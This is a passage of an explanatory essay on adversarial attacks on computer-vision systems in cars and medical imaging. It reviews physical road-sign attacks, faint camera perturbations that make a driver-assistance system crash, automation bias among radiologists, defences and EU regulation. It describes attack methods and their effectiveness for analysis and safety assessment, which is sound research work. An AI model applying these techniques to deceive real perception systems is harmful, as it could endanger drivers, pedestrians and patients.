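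| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

At close range, the two stronger attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At three times the distance, YOLO detected altered signs about as often as unaltered ones, although the fast gradient sign method had changed pixel values by as much as 51 levels. The altered patterns were so fine that distance blurred them out. But the detector also missed 72% of unaltered signs at that distance, so an attack had fewer detections to prevent.

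The same experiment shows that distance does not always help the detector. Patterns designed to fool a separate sign classifier were coarser, and one of them reduced YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at the shorter distance and from 30% to 7% at the longer one. Lu and colleagues conclude that each pattern works best at a particular distance and that a car could take a majority vote over many video frames. When they drove towards altered signs with a camera on the windscreen, the detector mislabelled one as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, such examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

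Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question with a method called Expectation Over Transformation. An ordinary attack looks for a change that works on one image. Theirs looks for a change that works on average over many random rotations, distances, lighting conditions and camera errors:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(\text{target}\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

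Here *x* is the original, *x′* is the altered version and *t* is a random transformation, such as a view of an object from a new angle. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen wrong label. The second term penalises the visible difference *d*, measured with a colour scale that approximates human vision, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Researchers designed the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball to fool an ImageNet classifier, then photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised it in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and recognised it in ten. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

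This shows that some attacks survive a changing viewpoint, but it does not fully settle the case of the approaching car. The experiment tested the turtle on a classifier that labels a whole picture, not a detector that must find a sign in a street scene. The search covered every rotation but only a narrow range of camera distances, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a sign looks ten times larger from 5 metres than from 50.

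Athalye and colleagues also found that covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Some of their altered images looked identical to the originals, while others were noticeably different. Later in 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, reported patterns that fooled YOLO and a second detector throughout video sequences, and some that worked on physical objects, but the patterns needed large changes. By the end of the year, both groups had shown that attacks can survive a change of viewpoint, but not that changing pixels by a few levels is enough to do so reliably.

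### Road signs and commercial cars

Later attacks on road signs used patterns designed for physical conditions from the start. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes one by Eykholt and colleagues that had high success rates in drive-by tests. In a set of example photographs taken from different distances and angles, it fooled a research classifier every time. The alterations were clearly visible, although a passer-by might have taken them for graffiti or wear.

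A research classifier is easier to study than the system in a car, which may combine many video frames and other information. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers had no access to the system's internal workings, but their printed signs consistently fooled it in real driving conditions. They tailored the patterns to speed-limit signs so that the patterns would be less noticeable, but did not aim to make them invisible.

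An attack that works on one system may not work on others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published attacks against commercial systems. Some attacks worked 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. According to the study, a likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations where they have detected signs.

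If a car's vision system remembers signs it has detected, hiding a sign from it should be harder than faking one. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of video frames, independently in each, and the car sees the sign in 20 frames. The chance that the system misses the sign in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If one detection is enough for the system to remember the sign, the attack fails 64% of the time. Under the same rule, a fake sign with only a 5% chance of detection in each frame has a 64% chance of being remembered. Success rates for single images can therefore greatly overstate or understate an attack's success against a whole system. The exact figures will differ in practice because real frames are not independent and a system may require several detections before it accepts a sign.

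### Changes that a pixel budget does not describe

Someone who alters a sign with a sticker is limited in practice by the sticker's size, the colours a printer can produce, and whether anyone will remove it, rather than by a cap on how much each pixel can change. The same sticker may change a few pixels in a camera's image from far away and thousands from close up, so it has no single perturbation size.

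The gap is wider with other sensors. A stereo camera estimates depth by matching points between two views, so the effect of a misleading pattern depends on how it looks from both positions. Many cameras read their sensors row by row, so a rapidly pulsing light can leave bright and dark bands in the picture even if a person sees steady light. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, so its image depends more on a surface's temperature and material than on its printed colours. Something invisible to a person can therefore change the recorded pixels a great deal, and a classifier's robust accuracy at 8/255 does not cover such changes.

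### Evidence of harm outside experiments

The medical, ballot and road-sign studies are all experiments, and none reports a patient, voter or driver harmed by an invisible perturbation. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", although cruder manipulation of records was extremely common. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard University, said in a summary of their article that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact in the real world.

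Those statements are seven years old and cannot rule out later cases. An invisible change to a medical file would also be hard to discover. The picture would look normal, the wrong answer could pass for an ordinary error, and an investigator without the original file or its hash would have nothing to compare it with. The lack of reported cases is better evidence that physical attacks on road signs have not happened, since a patterned sign stays in place where people can see and photograph it.

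## Does sensitivity to invisible changes make a system unsafe?

Researchers often justify work on adversarial examples by pointing to cars and medical scanners, but most of the experiments measure only a classifier's labels. An argument from wrong labels to an unsafe system needs four premises.

1. Some inputs look unchanged to people but make the system decide wrongly.
2. Such inputs will occur when the system is in use.
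3. The wrong decision will lead to a hazardous action.
4. Robustness to small pixel changes would remove the hazard.

If the first three hold, the sensitivity makes the system unsafe. The further claim that raising robust accuracy is the way to fix this also requires the fourth.

The first premise, that invisible changes can alter a network's output, holds for almost every ordinary network when pixels change by one or two levels out of 255. It is less certain at eight levels (8/255), because people can often see the change and occasionally see a different object. But invisibility matters to safety only if someone is supposed to look at the picture. Nobody inspects each frame from a car's camera, so a visible pattern there can do as much damage as an invisible one.

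### Accident and attack

Random pixel changes almost never produce the harmful pattern, because their effects mostly cancel out. Ordinary test photographs already contain sensor noise, so the error rate measured on them includes any mistakes that such noise causes.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared optimised and random changes to the camera images of a simulated car. The car's adaptive cruise control used a neural network to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead and keep that distance safe. Optimised changes caused a collision in all 1,000 simulated drives, while random changes to the same part of the image caused seven collisions.

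The second premise therefore depends on attackers having both a motive and a way to reach the image data. Nobody knows how often they will have both, and a defensible estimate of the rate of attack would require field studies of attacks on systems in use. Talluri lists such studies among the kinds of evidence missing from the nine sources that *AUTO-ART* analyses.

### From a wrong label to a wrong action

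A detector can miss a stop sign in one video frame without causing harm if the car has already registered the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with visible adversarial patches, filmed them from a road at 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with object tracking, route planning and speed control.

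The five tested attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames on average, but none made the car cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

The 71% figure overstates the effect of the attacks. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres the detector also missed every unaltered sign. The attacks therefore had little effect at the distances where the car still had time to brake.

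Tracking made up for many of the remaining misses. A typical tracker drops an object only after several missed frames in a row, six in one widely used driving system. Under one attack, the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole car, focusing on the distances that matter for braking. The car ran the sign in about 70% of trials on average, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the speed and the detector. In one case the detector missed the sign in about 98% of frames over the critical stretch, which makes six misses in a row 89% likely. A similar redesign of a patterned T-shirt raised the rate of collisions with a simulated pedestrian from 47% to 82%.

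The original attacks failed because their designers had optimised for the wrong thing, and the tracker gave much less protection once an attacker accounted for it. The simulation probably overstates even that protection. It drew each frame's result independently, whereas real misses tend to come in runs because consecutive frames look alike.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) draws the same distinction in the literature it reviews. Some researchers cause an arbitrary error and observe what the vehicle does, while others aim for the specific error that produces a particular failure, which is more effective.

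Those patches were visible, so the cruise-control study is better evidence about faint changes. Its perturbations altered only the part of the image showing the vehicle ahead, and they moved no channel value by more than 0.015 of the full range, or about four levels in an 8-bit image. The study tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on real roads. The researchers repeated the drives with a simulated driver, limits on acceleration and automatic emergency braking. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision.

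| Safeguards | Optimised changes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.7% |
| Driver and acceleration limits, with emergency braking switched off or using the altered camera images | 82.6% | 0% |
| Driver and acceleration limits, with emergency braking on a separate, unaltered camera | 48.7% | 0% |

Emergency braking that used the altered images did not reduce collisions. Giving the braking system a separate camera helped a great deal, but it still braked too late in nearly half of the drives because the car had closed the gap gradually.

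Adding radar did not prevent collisions either. Many systems blend the camera and radar distance estimates instead of checking one against the other. If the camera overestimates the distance by 16 metres, the radar is accurate, and both have equal weight, the blended estimate is 8 metres too far.

The simulated driver could respond to strange behaviour by the car or to an obviously altered picture on the display. By default, the driver noticed an altered picture only if the average change exceeded 15% of the full range of pixel values, about 38 levels, so they never noticed this attack in the picture. With the threshold at 1%, the attack succeeded in 20.4% of drives, and at 0.5% it always failed. But 1% is under three levels, and in a test with 30 people, the changes were almost imperceptible, so a real driver watching the road could not be expected to spot them.

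Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tried the attack on a real car running the same software. The car approached a dummy vehicle made of plastic pipe with a photograph of a car's rear attached. Without the attack, the car slowed and followed at a safe distance. Under attack, it hit the dummy, and the collision warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers assume an average driver needs to react.

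This attacker has to change live camera images inside the car, which means having already broken into its software or internal network. Someone with that access could instead command the car to accelerate. In tests, such commands caused collisions in 81.9% of drives without emergency braking but only 20.3% with it. When both cruise control and emergency braking used the altered images, collisions occurred in 82.6% of drives with or without emergency braking, because the images misled both functions. The faint perturbation therefore helped the attacker get past a safeguard that was much more effective against direct commands. This comparison assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the braking software itself, which is doubtful for someone who already has this much access.

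Newer driving systems use one network to turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four of these planners with a pixel budget of 8/255 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths against recorded traffic. Depending on the planner, 25.8% to 50.7% of the paths led to a collision. An earlier attack with the same budget reduced the planners' scores by 16% to 34%. The new one reduced them by 40% to 80% because it aimed to cause dangerous manoeuvres such as sudden braking. The pixel budget alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. The planner that combined separate safety checks performed best, but about a quarter of its paths still ended in a collision. The benchmark has no driver and no emergency brake, so these figures are closer to the first row of the table than to the other two.

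In longer simulated drives, an early error can compound, or the car can recover from it. *AD²* (2026) attacks driving systems with perturbation budgets of four and eight levels. It scores each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. This score is more informative than a count of wrong labels, but it doesn't measure how often people would be injured.

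### What a human reviewer can catch

A doctor reviewing a perturbed scan can't see the perturbation, so they can catch the classifier's error only by reaching a different diagnosis. That works if the doctor's judgement is independent of the classifier's, but several experiments suggest that it often isn't.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

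| Readers | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between readers' scores with correct and wrong suggestions doesn't show how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy, because the correct ones may have raised it.

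*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments with and without AI, using brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. The two studies differ on how well experience protects readers from AI errors, but this one had only three readers at each experience level and tested only false alarms.

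Neither experiment used adversarial images, but the readers faced the same situation that an invisible perturbation would create, an ordinary picture with a wrong suggestion. The results weaken the argument that a radiologist would easily notice a diagnosis that doesn't match the scan. They also suggest that having the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's would be a simple improvement.

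None of the medical experiments described earlier tested whether a faint perturbation would change a patient's treatment, so the evidence for the third premise is much stronger for cars than for medicine.

### Would pixel-level robustness remove the hazard?

Adversarial training leaves many errors even when perturbations stay within the size limit used in training. The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard still fails on about a quarter of attacked images, and someone attacking a car can wait for a frame on which the attack works. Zhou, Chen and colleagues tried simple filters instead, applying JPEG compression and coarser colours to the cruise-control images. These reduced the attack's success only at settings that made the car crash without any attack.

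Attackers can also make changes larger than the perturbation budget allows. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested adversarial training and randomized smoothing against adversarial eyeglass frames, which fool face recognition, and against stickers on stop signs. Both defences were moderately effective against the small changes they were designed for, but they were quite ineffective against the glasses and stickers in some settings and only somewhat better in others.

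*ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a test of 127 published models against adversarial patches, warns that defences are becoming too specialised for perturbation budgets such as 8/255 and fail against slightly different changes. For Talluri, average robustness across several kinds of change was 23.5 percentage points higher than robustness to the worst of them, so a good average can hide a serious weakness.

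Small-norm training doesn't make detectors resistant to adversarial patches, but training on patches can, at least when the patch size is known. *REAP* (2022) trained road-sign detectors on images with adversarial patches and then attacked them with patches 10 inches square. On one detector, even patches made separately for each image succeeded only 3% of the time.

The evidence on weather and blur is more mixed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that L-infinity adversarial training can strongly reduce a network's robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and low contrast. In the RobustBench demonstration, adversarially trained networks also did far worse than an ordinary one on foggy pictures. But *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) tested several adversarially trained CIFAR-10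 networks on noise, blur and compression, and all but the one trained with an L1 budget did better than a standard network.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of budget. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) points out that earlier studies used existing robust networks without adjusting the size of the perturbations used in training. Training a network for 8/255 may have reduced its accuracy more than was necessary to handle mild blur. The type of corruption also matters. Noise changes each pixel a little, as a small perturbation does, while fog shifts the brightness of whole regions by far more than any usual budget.

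This evidence contradicts the fourth premise as a general claim. Small-norm training removes part of one hazard, has mixed effects on robustness to weather and blur, and does little to protect against stickers.

### Robust accuracy is not a failure rate

A robust accuracy of 0% doesn't mean that the system fails every time someone uses it. The expected number of harmful errors also depends on how often attacks happen and how often an error leads to harm. If *q* is the share of decisions that someone attacks, then for *N* decisions

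$$\text{harm} = N\big[(1-q)\,e\,h + q\,a\,h_a\big]$$

where *e* is the ordinary error rate, *a* is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *h* and *hₐ* are the chances that an ordinary error and an attacker's error cause harm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two networks each make a million decisions a year. Network A has an ordinary error rate of 1% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Network B, which is adversarially trained, has an ordinary error rate of 4% and a robust accuracy of 70%. Ordinary errors cause harm 1% of the time. Errors caused by an attacker do harm 50% of the time, because the attacker picks the damaging ones.

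| Invented setting | Decisions attacked | Harmful errors, network A | Harmful errors, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in a locked factory | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100.5 | 400.1 |
| Photographs sent in with insurance claims | 1 in 100 | 5,099 | 1,896 |

In the factory, replacing A with B would quadruple the harm, although B's robust accuracy is 70 points higher. For the insurance claims, the same replacement would cut the harm by more than half. The two networks cause equal harm when someone attacks about one decision in 1,170, or 0.09%. That threshold is far below the 7.1% for total errors in Goodfellow's example, mainly because errors caused by an attacker are assumed here to be 50 times more likely to cause harm than other errors.

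The calculation's weakest assumption is that *q* is fixed. Weather follows roughly the same pattern from year to year, but attackers respond to opportunities. If someone publishes an easy attack on a widely used system, *q* can jump, and every copy of the system is vulnerable at once. The estimate of *a* could also be too high or too low. Robust accuracy is measured against an attacker who can edit pixels exactly, within a budget, so it overstates the success of someone who can only place objects in front of a camera and understates the success of someone who can exceed the budget.

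### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit law on the subject. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It names adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate", but it doesn't specify a norm for measuring pixel changes, a limit on their size or a minimum robust accuracy.

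Article 15 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

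Cars fall under a separate part of Annex I, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that, under Articles 102 to 109, the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws for products in that part.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that the Act, unlike machine-learning research, classes resistance to adversarial examples as "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" only for accidental causes, such as faults and changed conditions. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte et al. interpret the requirement for attacks as slightly lower, because a provider has less control over what outsiders do.

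They also stress that the duty applies to the whole system, including its sensors and backup plans, not only to the model. The Act allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable given the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider could therefore argue that a sensitive network is acceptable because attackers can't reach its input or because an independent safeguard limits the damage. High robust accuracy on a benchmark would not by itself show that the system meets the duty.

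Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a provider can test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

The main standards for vehicles regulate how manufacturers manage risk. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. It leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and calls for a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system and assess a list of threats, including tampering with the data a sensor collects.

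The US Food and Drug Administration asks medical device manufacturers for threat models and security testing in its cybersecurity guidance. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists evasion (altering inputs to deceive a model) as a threat to consider. Neither document specifies how large a pixel change a device must withstand or sets a minimum robust accuracy.

The omission is defensible because 8/255 is a research convention and does not mark the point at which a change becomes visible or dangerous. But it also lets two manufacturers call their systems appropriately secure after testing them against very different attackers.

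### Should the sensitivity disqualify a system?

The argument for disqualifying systems that are sensitive to invisible changes starts from Goodfellow's point that an attacker can find a rare error and repeat it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues note that malware spread through software updates could affect a whole fleet of vehicles at once. The usual safeguards are weakest against these errors, because reviewers can't see the change and it also misleads any backup that uses the same camera. Nobody can estimate the rate of attacks from past incidents, and security engineers don't normally wait for an incident before fixing a known vulnerability.

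Sensitivity to invisible changes could also make a system unsafe without an attacker. A network that changes its answer when the picture looks the same is relying on something other than what people see in it. Its good test results may then depend on patterns that hold in the test images but could disappear with a new camera or in another hospital. This is plausible, but the evidence on weather and blur counts against using pixel-level robustness to test for it. If reliance on faint patterns were the main cause of failures in new conditions, training against small-norm perturbations should help consistently, but it has often made performance in fog worse.

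People who see this sensitivity as one risk among several can reply that an attacker who can alter a car's camera images has already broken into the car, and that keeping intruders out also stops cruder attacks. An attacker outside the car can more easily use stickers or lights, or steal signs, and robustness to small pixel changes doesn't prevent any of these. Robust networks also make more errors on unaltered images, and those errors occur every day. Rejecting every sensitive network would rule out nearly all current vision systems, including some that may be safer than the people or older machines they would replace.

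The second argument is stronger for a system whose images outsiders can't alter and whose safeguards use separate data. It depends on both conditions, which engineers can check. An insurer's system meets neither if claimants upload their own photographs and the insurer pays out based on the classifier's answer alone. Robust accuracy near zero would then be a good reason not to rely only on the classifier.
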